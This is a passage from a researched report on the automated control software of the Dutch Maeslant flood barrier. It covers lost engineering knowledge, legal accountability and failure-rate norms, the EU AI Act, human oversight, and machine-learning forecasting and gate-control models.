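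Goorden and colleagues also tried to avoid creating another specification that nobody can read. Their document describes each part of the model in plain text, in mathematical notation and in the language of the software tool, so experts on BOS who don't know the mathematics can still check it. Modellers can also use the document to record why they made their choices.

This is a sensible precaution, because engineers in industry also tend to lack experience with the new method. Some of the companies that answered Rijkswaterstaat's questions about BESW advised against working with models at all. If the agency adopts supervisor synthesis and too few engineers learn it, in thirty years it may again own a precise description that few people can use, and the plain text would then be the most valuable part.

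Researchers have also applied model checking, the technique behind Spin, to the software that moves the gates. A computer could search, for example, for any sequence of events in which the machinery pushes a gate against a closed door. Such a search can find errors in situations that have never occurred at the barrier and so don't appear in the 2,100 incident reports. But the result is reliable only if the model matches the running code. If engineers had based the model on the reconstruction of BESL while 77 questions were still open, their proof might not have applied to the software the barrier uses.

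### A machine, suppliers or neglect

The best-documented gaps in knowledge concern BESL and BESH, which carry out orders and decide very little. If automatic decision-making had caused this loss of knowledge, the gaps should be largest for the software that decides. If an official gave every order to close the Maeslant barrier, engineers would still need something like BESL to move the two 210-metre gates, and they would have the same 77 questions about it. The comparison is imperfect because AcICT's 2023 review did not examine BOS, the software that makes the decisions. BOS's specifications are also difficult to read, and the reasons for its rules are difficult to recover.

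Suppliers account for part of the problem. Rijkswaterstaat did not know which parts of the BESL code it could share, and without that code it could not answer all its questions. But the agency had agreed to the contracts and kept using systems with inadequate documentation. AcICT also found that other firms specialise in maintaining and documenting old industrial software, so Rijkswaterstaat may have had options it did not use.

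An owner that knows little about its systems also struggles to challenge its suppliers. Monterie (2026), in *Adviescollege ICT verwijt topambtenaren slappe sturing op ict-projecten*, reports that AcICT found this problem throughout the Dutch government. Maintenance was often neglected, and public bodies were regularly poor clients, partly because they lacked knowledge. The weakness at Rijkswaterstaat is therefore not unique to flood barriers.

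Neglect explains more than the other two. According to Dagblad010's *Rekenkamer* (2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the government had put new infrastructure ahead of maintenance for decades. The infrastructure ministry had signs that it was spending too little on upkeep as early as 1997, the year the Maeslant barrier opened. The value of postponed maintenance has more than doubled since 2016. The authorities recently restricted the use of several bridges because of structural problems, so neglect also affects structures that make no decisions.

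Rijkswaterstaat has described the same pattern across its network. Its *Staat van de Infrastructuur*, which covers 2024, calls the infrastructure ageing and prone to faults, and says extra control measures keep it safe and usable. 1848.nl's *Staat van de Infrastructuur Rijkswaterstaat en ProRail 2025* (2026), a letter to parliament, reports that the agency needs such measures more and more often. The government has since set aside €18 billion for maintaining infrastructure of all kinds, and cancelled many new projects to free up money, according to EenVandaag.

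Lack of money and attention cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Rijkswaterstaat tried several times to replace BESW and failed. Money can pay for engineers, but they need years to learn how an unusual barrier works, and they can learn some of it only from people who already know.

People can lose such knowledge without any software. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads no longer knew how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had since retired or left. When engineers restarted production, the material did not come out right. They eventually found that their cleaner modern process removed an impurity that the original product had needed. The earlier workers had not known about the impurity, so even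 complete records of what they knew would not have included it.

Still, automation makes this kind of neglect easier to miss. An inspector can see and measure rust on a gate. Software does not wear out, so BESL can work as well today as it did ten years ago while fewer people are able to repair it. An owner may discover this loss only when it has to replace the hardware.

Automation also removes one way people keep their knowledge. At the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, staff must know the closing rule to apply it, and a newcomer can learn it by working beside them. The Maeslant barrier can close without anyone knowing why BOS takes its steps in a certain order, so Rijkswaterstaat has to pay for that knowledge separately, through training, documents and experts' time. That spending is easy to cut, because the gates will still close in the next test without it.

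The duty team may still be able to judge BOS, because the closing rule is short and public and the team has other forecasts to compare with the system's result. Schmitz and Bryson's condition for using AI in government, that users can check the results without understanding the inner workings, could therefore still be met during a storm. But the power to repair, improve and replace the system has weakened, and the argument that people keep control relies heavily on that power. Rijkswaterstaat still has it in law, but can use it only slowly and with outside help.

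The 2011 contract for BOS ends in 2028, two years before BESW reaches the end of its life. If Rijkswaterstaat wants a real choice of supplier by then, another firm has to start learning how BOS works while the people who can explain it are still there.

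## Who answers for an automatic decision

If only a few people can explain why BOS takes its steps in a certain order, it may be hard to say who should answer for its mistakes. If BOS left the gates open in a storm and the sea flooded part of Rotterdam, residents would want someone to explain what had happened, someone to take the blame and someone to pay for the damage, and these could be three different people or organisations.

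### Explaining, taking the blame and paying

An organisation needs records, and people who can interpret them, to explain a decision. To blame someone, it has to show that they did something wrong or failed to do something they should have done. But the law can make an owner pay even if nobody was at fault.

Under Dutch law, the owner of a defective structure may have to pay for the damage it causes even if the owner did nothing wrong. In August 2003, after a very dry summer, a peat dyke at the Dutch village of Wilnis slid sideways and water flooded a housing estate. The municipality sued the water board that managed the dyke. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the law on defective structures also applies to dykes, but it told the lower courts to consider what experts had known about the danger and how much money the water board had.

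If the sea flooded Rotterdam, most residents could not claim on their home insurance, because Dutch policies usually exclude floods from the sea. A 1998 law lets the state compensate people for part of the damage from freshwater floods, but the government has to make a special decision to extend it to seawater floods. Residents would therefore depend on that decision or on a lawsuit. Whether a computer or an official had left the gates open would make little difference to either.

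### A failure rate written into law

Dutch law says a good deal about how reliable a barrier must be, and hardly anything about who gives the order to close it. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), a review of the norms for barriers and dams that have other dykes behind them, lists two kinds of limit for the six storm surge barriers:

| Barrier | Chance of collapse while closed, per year | Chance of failing to close, each time it needs to |
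|---|---|---|
| Maeslant | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Hartel | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Hollandsche IJssel | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Ramspol | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Eastern Scheldt | 1 in 10,000 | no single figure |
| Haringvliet | 1 in 1,000 | no single figure |

The evaluation still lists 1 in 200 for the Hollandsche IJssel barrier. Rijkswaterstaat is adapting that barrier's emergency controls and machinery to meet the stricter norm of 1 in 1,500.

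The last two barriers in the table have many gates, and one stuck gate does much less harm than ten. For these barriers, Rijkswaterstaat calculates how high the water behind the barrier would rise with different combinations of gates stuck open. At the Eastern Scheldt, the calculated level may be no more than 10 centimetres higher than with a perfect barrier.

The yearly limits come from a rule that a barrier's collapse may add no more than about a tenth to the flood risk that the law allows for the dykes behind it:

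*P*(barrier fails) ≤ *P*(flood allowed) / (10 × *P*(flood if the barrier fails)).

For example, if the law allows a flood once in 10,000 years and a collapse would cause one in a third of cases, the barrier may collapse once in about 33,000 years. (These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the Maeslant norm.)

Rijkswaterstaat explains that separate norms keep the responsibilities of different managers apart. Without them, the manager of a dyke could not know how strong to make it, because that would depend on how well somebody else looked after the barrier. The calculations for the dykes behind the Maeslant barrier already allow for it failing to close once in 100 times. If it fails more often, those dykes protect people less well than their managers think, even though the managers have done nothing wrong.

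Twice a year, Rijkswaterstaat recalculates each barrier's chance of failing to close, using a diagram of everything that could go wrong. Every twelve years it formally assesses the barriers against their standards (an older law required a test every five years), and parliament receives the results. The ministry also reviews every twelve years whether the standards are still suitable. The minister answers to parliament for the agency's work and reports on water policy every May, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *De Staat van Ons Water 2025*.

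### A closure without an author

The norm applies equally whether a computer or an official closes the barrier. It limits the rate of failure over many closures, so it doesn't require a person to decide any particular closure. Someone can still explain a particular decision by using the records to show what BOS had forecast and how that compared with the closing level, even if no person weighed the decision that night.

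A single failure would not prove that the barrier had missed its norm, since the norm allows for some failures. It would still be strong evidence. Suppose that engineers are 90 per cent sure the barrier fails once in 100 closures, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 10, as a study concluded in 2003. After one failed closure, the chance that they have the worse barrier rises to

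(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 53%.

One successful closure lowers the probability that the barrier falls short of its norm only from 10 to about 9 per cent. Because parliament can learn so little from a single closure, it has to rely on the agency's calculations.

The main weakness of holding an agency to a failure rate is that an engineer could leave a possible failure out of the calculation and nobody might notice for decades, whereas everyone would know by morning if an official wrongly left the gates open. Waasdorp's work suggests that such omissions could mean the true chance of failure is up to ten times higher than calculated. Somebody therefore has to answer for the calculation as they would for a decision.

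In other ways, a norm is a better form of accountability. It lets Parliament object to a bad failure rate before anyone drowns, rather than criticise a bad decision afterwards. Johan van Veen's superiors could ignore his warnings about weak dykes before 1953 partly because no law stated how safe the dykes had to be. An engineer with similar worries today can point to a number that the government is legally bound to meet. The norm also covers pumps, doors and maintenance, which account for most of the risk. An official who answered only for the decision to close would not be accountable for an unrepaired pump.

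The approach would be much harder to defend in a benefits office. Everyone behind a flood barrier shares its protection, and no resident is entitled to a perfect closure. But anyone sent a debt notice is entitled to a correct one, so the office could not justify a false notice by showing that its error rate was within the limit.

### The missing norm for reopening

The law limits how often a barrier may fail to close, but not how often it may fail to reopen. At Rotterdam, the rivers keep flowing behind the closed gates, so the builders of BOS set a stricter requirement for opening than for closing.

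The models behind the dyke norms assume that the barrier always opens again. According to Rijkswaterstaat's evaluation, nobody has shown that the risk of it failing to reopen is small enough to ignore. The agency has some information about how reliably the Maeslant barrier opens, and uses it in running the barrier. But it has no legal duty to report this reliability, and its researchers knew of no agreement with the ministry about how high it should be.

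They recommended studying the problem and, if it affects flood safety, setting a measurable, enforceable requirement. The study would start with two other sites, the Haringvliet and the Volkerak locks. In January 2026 the minister told parliament that the existing norms did not need to change and that the ministry would follow up on the recommendations where necessary (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein*, 2026).

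Rijkswaterstaat wrote this evaluation of norms that it has to meet itself. The ministry commissioned it and an outside consultant criticised drafts, but the agency still had an obvious interest in easy norms. It nevertheless asked for an additional norm, for reopening the gates. A clear requirement would also protect the agency from blame for failing to do something nobody had told it to do. If the gates stuck shut today and the river flooded a town, the minister would have to explain it to parliament, but neither could refer to a standard that the barrier had met or missed.

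### When a barrier misses its norm

Two of the six barriers turned out in 2025 not to meet their legal requirements, and the consequences were mostly practical and political. Harold van Waveren assured EenVandaag that Rijkswaterstaat's extra measures were enough to keep the country safe, and called the country the best-protected delta in the world. As far as the public record shows, no port had closed and no one had lost their job because of the failure to meet the requirements.

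Publicity is the useful penalty when a flood barrier is unreliable, because it gives parliament a reason to demand a plan and provide money for repairs. Some harsher penalties would make little sense. A court could not sensibly order people to stop using the barrier until it was safer, because an unreliable barrier is better than none. A fine would take money from the agency that has to pay for the repairs.

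Parliament may share the blame, however. In a budget debate in October 2026, the member of parliament Habtamu de Hoop asked the minister, Vincent Karremans, to reflect on the role of Karremans's own party, which had supplied many of the ministers responsible for infrastructure. Karremans replied that all parties, including his own, had kept asking for new projects, and that this had contributed to the shortage of money for maintenance (Dagblad010, *Karremans looft ingenieurs waterwerken, oppositie wil plannen*, 2026). If every party is to blame, voters can't punish any of them, and the people who are supposed to hold the minister to account helped cause the problem.

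When a barrier misses its norm, the government can also change the norm, as it did when the Maeslant barrier could not achieve 1 failure in 1,000 closures. This can be legitimate if the government does it openly and deals with the extra risk behind the barrier. It would be more worrying if an agency could revise the calculation until the barrier passed. According to the evaluation, better models of the water could loosen or tighten the requirements, so outsiders need to be able to check which assumptions changed and why.

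### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that automation can leave nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this in 2004. People are responsible for what a machine does, he reasoned, only if they can predict its behaviour and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would be unfair to blame either of them, and a machine cannot take the blame. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept what he called a responsibility gap.

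BOS does not learn, so it doesn't create this kind of gap. Its engineers wrote the rules and could work out in advance what it would do with a given forecast. It comes closest when an engineer retires and nobody else knows why a rule is there. But Rijkswaterstaat could have had the reasons written down, and an owner is responsible for ignorance it could have prevented, much as a drunk driver is responsible for being unfit to drive.

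In 2015, the philosopher Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, even for learning machines. People decide through laws, contracts and professional standards who will answer for a machine, and they can refuse to use one until somebody accepts that duty. Schmitz and Bryson similarly insist on lines of accountability that lead to people. A defender of Matthias can object that signing a contract doesn't make a person guilty. An owner who agrees to pay for any harm a machine causes may still have done nothing wrong.

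Both arguments can be right, because Johnson's is strongest on who explains a failure and who pays for it, while Matthias's is about who deserves blame. If the Maeslant barrier failed to close, the state could explain the failure and compensate the victims, yet an investigation might find that everyone had done their job well. A norm of 1 failure in 100 makes this possible, just as a steel part can break despite careful inspection. The danger is that people will look for a culprit anyway and choose whoever was in the control room.

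### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where many people blamed the operators for misreading the reactor. A valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light in the control room had gone out when the system sent the signal to close it.

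A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 is a clearer example. An Uber test car hit a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct what happened from the official investigation:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The employee at the wheel was looking down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman, then misclassified her for about four seconds |
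| 1.5 | The car first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The car warned the employee |
| 0.02 | The employee took the wheel |

The employee had a duty to watch the road and was not doing so. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without giving her anything to do, its software could not classify a pedestrian who crossed the road outside a crossing, and the warning came too late for anyone to act on. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability fell on her as well, but Uber had settled with the victim's relatives within two weeks of the crash.

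Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes "quasi-automation", in which a machine effectively makes the decision and a person approves it as a formality. A European border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and in practice is unlikely to ignore a computer's suggestion to search someone. The guard is personally liable for a wrongful search, while the people who wrote the software are not. Wagner adds that quasi-automation can also weaken the public's rights. European data protection law has special safeguards for fully automated decisions, and an organisation may avoid them by adding a person who simply approves what the machine decides.

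He proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. They give a mixed but fairly favourable picture of the team at the Maeslant barrier:

| Sign of quasi-automation | The Maeslant team |
|---|---|
| Little time | Hours to question a decision to close, but only minutes if a gate tilts |
| Little training | Specialists, with at least four training sessions a season |
| Much personal liability | The agency and the minister formally answer for the barrier |
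| Little support | 15 to 20 colleagues during a closure |
| The person has to adapt to the machine | The team follows BOS's timetable |
| Missing information | The team has its own screen and separate government forecasts |
| The person rarely changes the decision | The team did not need to overrule BOS during Storm Pia |

The last sign is a poor guide here, because an overseer who never disagrees may be a rubber stamp but may also be watching a machine that is nearly always right. If the team regularly overruled BOS to prove its independence, Rotterdam would be less safe. Simulated failures would be a better test, because trainers would know which decisions the team should have rejected. The barrier also differs from Wagner's cases in that the gates close without the team's approval and nobody pretends that the team makes the decision.

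The team could still become a moral crumple zone. If BOS failed to order a closure and nobody noticed, journalists would probably ask about the people on duty before asking about a hydraulic model from the 1990s. One good defence against this is that Rijkswaterstaat tries to calculate how often its staff will make mistakes. An agency that has allowed for some human error can't reasonably treat each honest error as misconduct.

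Wagner recommends civil aviation's approach, where a 2014 EU regulation calls for a "just culture". Staff do not face punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but they do for gross negligence and deliberate violations. This makes it safer to report mistakes, so the organisation can correct whatever caused them. The approach would suit a flood barrier well, because there are so few storm closures to learn from that Rijkswaterstaat needs staff to report anything that goes wrong in one.

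### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design the systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret its results, and ignore or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

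Article 14 almost certainly does not apply to BOS. If it did, a flood barrier would be an awkward case, because neither an open gate nor a closed one is always safe.

BOS is probably not an AI system under the Act, which defines one as a system that infers from its input how to produce results such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that carry out operations automatically under rules that people alone have defined. BOS's script fits this exclusion because engineers wrote every condition. The forecast is less clear because it is a prediction, but BOS calculates it with hydraulic models that people built from known physics, not by finding its own patterns in data. However, the preamble includes some programs that draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, so being rule-based doesn't always exclude a system from the Act. A court might therefore have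 to settle the question if a case depended on it.

It probably won't matter, because flood defence is not on the list of high-risk uses. Under critical infrastructure, the list covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A storm surge barrier doesn't supply water. The preamble also describes these components, such as water pressure monitors, as protecting infrastructure that can work without them, whereas BOS runs the barrier. The Act can also classify safety components in products such as machinery as high-risk, but that also requires the component to be AI.

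Even if an infrastructure system were listed, residents would have little right to an explanation of its decisions. The Act gives people that right when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but it makes an exception for critical infrastructure.

Under the latest timetable, the duty of oversight does not apply yet either. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither concerns a barrier like this one. The rules that bind Rijkswaterstaat during a storm are therefore still those of Dutch flood-defence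 law.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

Critics doubt that a duty of oversight guarantees much even where it applies. Chiodo and colleagues divide such arrangements into three types, using a route planner as an example:

- In **trivial monitoring**, the planner shows the driver one route to accept or reject.
- In **endpoint action**, it offers several routes and the driver chooses.
- In **involved interaction**, it asks the driver questions throughout and uses the answers to work out a route.

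They argue that words such as "effective" and "meaningful" in European law rule out trivial monitoring, but that the law doesn't explain what organisations should do instead. A system meant to inform a human decision can also come to count as making the decision itself. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a case about Schufa, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. It held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even if a bank employee could formally have decided otherwise.

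Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because people can see more of the machine's reasoning and correct it along the way. But they accept that the more often a person and a machine influence each other, the harder it becomes to tell which of them caused a bad result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it.

Courts have found ways round the problem, at least for payment. Chiodo and colleagues cite British workers who developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, so nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled that each employer should pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the law to let victims claim the full amount from any one employer, and the employers could then settle the shares among themselves.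 After a flood, the state could similarly pay the victims first and argue with its suppliers later.

The case for involved interaction is theoretical. It looks weak for the Maeslant barrier, because each extra approval step would give the team another chance to delay a closure or wrongly cancel it.

Dutch flood policy offers a better test of whether oversight is real. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat is considering a looser norm for a stretch of dyke behind the Hollandsche IJssel barrier. This would rely on staff being able to close the barrier in an emergency by deliberately departing from the standard procedure if it failed. The ministry says it must first find out whether this is feasible and what would guarantee it. Under this approach, human intervention counts towards safety only if somebody can show that it works.

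Oversight during a storm also comes too late to change most of the important choices. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to a system's results when people made the important choices while designing it. He mainly discusses systems that adapt as they run, but the point also applies to the barrier's fixed rules. The closing level and the failure norm are public, and parliament can debate them. It is harder for parliament to debate details such as what BOS does when the port does not answer.

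Santoro suggests that governments require suppliers to show how a system will respect its limits before they win the contract. Rijkswaterstaat can do this when it replaces BESW and again when the contract for BOS ends in 2028. It could require suppliers to hand over the code, record the reason for each rule and keep logs that outside investigators can read. If a closure failed, the agency could then explain what had happened without relying on the company that might be at fault.

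## Whether a system that learns changes the answer

People wrote the rules in BOS, so Rijkswaterstaat can ask a supplier to record the reason for each one. A system that learns from data has no such set of written rules. Its developers choose the examples, the general form of the model and a measure of how badly it performs. A computer then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that measure as small as possible.

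A barrier could use a learning system to forecast the water level or to decide whether to close the gates. The forecast is easier to supervise, because anyone can compare it with the tide gauge reading the next day. Someone judging a decision has to work out what would have happened if the system had made the other choice.

### Forecasts without equations

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the time of the forecast. A learned model doesn't use these equations. In training, it takes the weather at a past moment and predicts the weather several hours later, and the computer adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. After enough examples, the model also makes good forecasts for days outside the training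 data.

The US National Hurricane Center has used a model of this kind from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, since 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that the model had so far predicted the tracks of that year's storms more accurately than the center's official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and Isaias came ashore there. But the center's blend of several models forecast the storm's strength more accurately.

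People still issue the official forecast. They combine the best learned and physical models and turn the result into warnings. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters also provide continuity, since a model's prediction can change sharply from one update to the next.

Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, pointed out that nobody knows why a learned model gets a forecast right or wrong, which makes it harder to overrule. A forecaster who distrusts a physical model can look for a mistake in how it represents a particular process, but must judge a learned model mostly by its past record. If that record is better than the forecaster's own, departing from the model will usually make the forecast worse. This somewhat supports the view that control passes to the machine, although the center's forecasters still have physical models for comparison.

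A barrier depends on forecasts of the worst storms, but the data used to train AI models contain few such storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that AI models were worse than physical models at predicting one unusual kind of storm, typhoons that turn suddenly. In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues trained a model without the strongest tropical cyclones, found that it could not forecast Category 5 storms, and concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker events. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which reports this result, still treats whether they can as an open question.

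Newer evidence is more favourable to learned models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested them on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared from 2025, one of DeepMind's models forecast the track better than the leading European physical system. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that learned models also forecast record-breaking heat better than the European system in every region they examined. They argue that many earlier tests were unfair because those tests compared single forecasts instead of ranges of possible outcomes.

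The distinction matters at a barrier because a single number can leave out a serious risk, as it may have done in Venice in 2020. If the water has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2.70 metres and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 3.50, the average is 2.86 metres, and a closing rule that uses only the average would leave the gates open. A model that gives the whole range helps only if the rule uses that range.

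Chalumeau and colleagues also found that the learned models tended to underestimate peak winds. The force of wind on water grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a wind forecast that is 10 per cent too low makes the forecast surge about 19 per cent too low (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). For a 2-metre surge, that is an error of 38 centimetres, which could easily keep the barrier from closing. The error may be smaller for North Sea storms, which are broader than tropical cyclones.

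### Learned models of the North Sea

No storm surge barrier yet appears to use a forecast from a machine-learning model to decide when to close. *Flo* (Kristensen, Matuszak and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the models closest to practical use, from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute. The model learned from 16 years of surges simulated by a physical model. Its typical error against 98 tide gauges, in years outside its training data, was 12.4 centimetres, compared with 12.6 for the physical model.

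The test period included Storm Xaver in December 2013, which brought one of the highest surges in a century to parts of the German coast. At the peak, Flo's water levels were within 20 centimetres of the physical model's, and mostly lower. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that Flo doesn't need many extreme examples because the physics of a surge is simple. That is a good reason to expect more from a learned surge model than from a learned hurricane model. However, the test used reconstructed weather, not forecasts, and the institute has not yet put Flo into daily use. An extra error of 20 centimetres would have mattered during Storm Pia, when the forecast was at the closing level.

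Dutch researchers are working on similar models. Tromp, Zhao and Verlaan (2026), in *Machine learning emulators for predicting storm surges in the North Sea*, study learned models that imitate a physical one. A project document from ECMWF (2026), the European weather forecasting centre, describes plans to train a surge model on simulated data equivalent to about 9,000 years. If a barrier closes once in ten years, a 43-year record would contain about four storms that reach the closing level, and 9,000 years would contain about 900. But the simulated storms are only as realistic as the model that produced them. The Netherlands Centre for Coastal Research describes a study closer to daily operations, which tested learned forecasts of salt levels outside the Haringvliet sluices 48 hours ahead.

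A learned forecast could weaken a safeguard at Rotterdam. The duty team can catch a large error in BOS because government forecasters make a separate forecast. If engineers trained a new model for BOS on the output of the government's model, the two models would tend to be wrong in the same storms. Using the learned forecast as an additional check would avoid this.

If BOS used a forecast learned from data, it would probably count as an AI system under the EU AI Act, though flood defence would still not be on the Act's high-risk list. People would still choose the 3-metre closing level, and they could check the forecast against about 700 high tides a year. Most of the argument that people keep control would therefore still hold, although they would find it harder to explain a bad forecast.

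### A network that runs gates in Florida

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *FIDLAR*, let a learned system choose what the gates do. They designed it for a coastal river system in South Florida, where operators can release water before a storm to make room for rain and high tides. It consists of two neural networks, models made of many simple connected calculations:

1. The Manager receives 72 hours of measurements of rain, tide, water levels, gates and pumps, along with the predicted rain and tide for the next 24 hours. It proposes settings for three gates and two pumps for each of those 24 hours.
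2. The Evaluator predicts the water levels that would result at four places.
3. During training, the computer calculates how to change the Manager's numbers so that the predicted levels improve.

"Improve" has a precise meaning. If *h* is the predicted water level in feet, the computer minimises

*c*<sub>1</sub> Σ max(*h* − 3.5, 0)² + *c*<sub>2</sub> Σ min(*h*, 0)²,

added up over every place and hour. A level between 0 and 3.5 feet costs nothing. Because of the squares, water 2 feet above the upper limit counts four times as much as water 1 foot above it. Without the second term, the network could prevent floods by draining the river, a small example of Wiener's warning about wrongly stated purposes. The weights *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> set the balance between flooding and wasting water.

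The researchers trained the networks on the first 80 per cent of their hourly data from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on the rest. In the table, a station-hour is one hour at one of the four places.

| Method | Station-hours above 3.5 feet | Station-hours below 0 feet | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened under the existing rules | 427 | 5,116 | not stated |
| Genetic algorithm, which tries many schedules and recombines the best | 343 | 1,817 | about 30 hours (estimate) |
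| FIDLAR | 114 | 617 | 4.9 seconds |

FIDLAR's 73 per cent reduction in the time above the flood limit is a prediction. The first row shows measured water levels, whereas the other two show what the Evaluator predicted. When the researchers gave the Evaluator the gate settings that operators had used, it predicted 439 station-hours of flooding, close to the actual 427, which suggests that it is reliable for familiar settings. But the Manager had learned to find schedules that the Evaluator scored well, which could include some that it scored well by mistake. A physical model could have provided a more independent check in about 45 minutes, though it was less accurate on the recorded data.

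FIDLAR has not run real gates, as Shi (2025) acknowledges in *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems*. Shi adds that people take around six hours to adjust the gates, and proposes smoothing the computer's hourly schedule into fixed six-hour settings that people could carry out. People would then carry out the machine's decisions by hand, whereas at Rotterdam they watch while the machine acts. The tide takes about six hours to go from low to high, so smoothing could remove the timing that made the schedule good.

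### Stating and checking the rule

Anyone can state BOS's closing rule in a sentence, but FIDLAR's developers can state only what it minimises, not exactly when it will open a gate. They produced a map of which tide data most influenced its decisions, and predicted high tides mattered most. The gates opened widest around low tide, when water could run out to sea. An experienced operator would find this sensible. The map does not show what FIDLAR would do if very heavy rain fell at high tide.

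A learned policy is more like an experienced official than like Weber's ideal bureaucrat, because the policy and the official may both act consistently and well without being able to state the rule. But an official can at least discuss a strange case with colleagues beforehand.

A threshold is also much easier to test. If the code contains a single comparison, and it closes the barrier at 3.01 metres but not at 2.99, engineers know what it will do at 4 metres. For BOS, they had formal specifications of how most of the modules should behave. FIDLAR's Manager takes in 840 numbers. Even if each could have only two values, there would be more than 10<sup>250</sup> combinations, so testers can only try a sample and hope that the system behaves similarly on the rest.

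Some learned controllers are easier to read. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) developed one for the 14 gates that people now operate at Hvide Sande in Denmark. Its output is a decision tree, a series of questions about water levels, wind and waiting boats that leads to an action. In three simulated three-day periods, it always kept the fjord behind the gates within its 25-centimetre safe range. A controller that followed the operators' written guidelines did so 63 to 82 per cent of the time.

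The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the guideline controller never went more than 2 centimetres outside the safe range. The learned controller also had an almost perfect forecast, while the guideline controller used none. Some of the benefit may have come from the forecast, which a written rule could also use.

The Danish system would learn a new policy with each new forecast, about every six hours. Engineers could approve the method in advance, but they could hardly approve the particular policy running on a given night. This comes close to Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. FIDLAR stays the same after training, so its owner can at least test the version that will run.

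### Storms outside the data

In the Florida data, the water never rose above 4.05 feet, about 17 centimetres over the flood limit. An 11-year record has about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>11</sup>) of including a once-in-a-century storm. If a hurricane raised the river to 7 feet, neither network would have learned from anything similar. The Manager might still open the right gates, but its good results in ordinary floods would be weak evidence that it would do so.

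A written closing level applies to any height of water. But the people who set it also learned from past storms, and Shi and colleagues argue that rules based on experience may fail in very rare events. The closing rule also needs a good forecast. Its advantage is that if a strange storm makes the forecast wrong, the response to the forecast is still predictable.

Engineers can set written limits on a learned policy. FIDLAR cannot set a gate beyond its minimum or maximum opening, but this doesn't guarantee a safe water level. At Hvide Sande, a fixed rule closes all the gates if the water levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre. Kristjansen and colleagues want to add a "shield" that blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state, but they leave this to future work.

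At Rotterdam, a simple arrangement would be to close the barrier whenever the forecast exceeds 3 metres, keep it open below 2.65, and let a learned policy decide in between. The water reaches 2.65 metres about once in two years and the closing level about once in ten, so the policy would decide about four storms a decade. With the same forecast, it could never leave the barrier open in a storm for which BOS would now close it on account of Rotterdam's water level. At worst, it would add some needless closures. (The separate limit for Dordrecht would have to remain too.)

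### Changing a goal instead of a number

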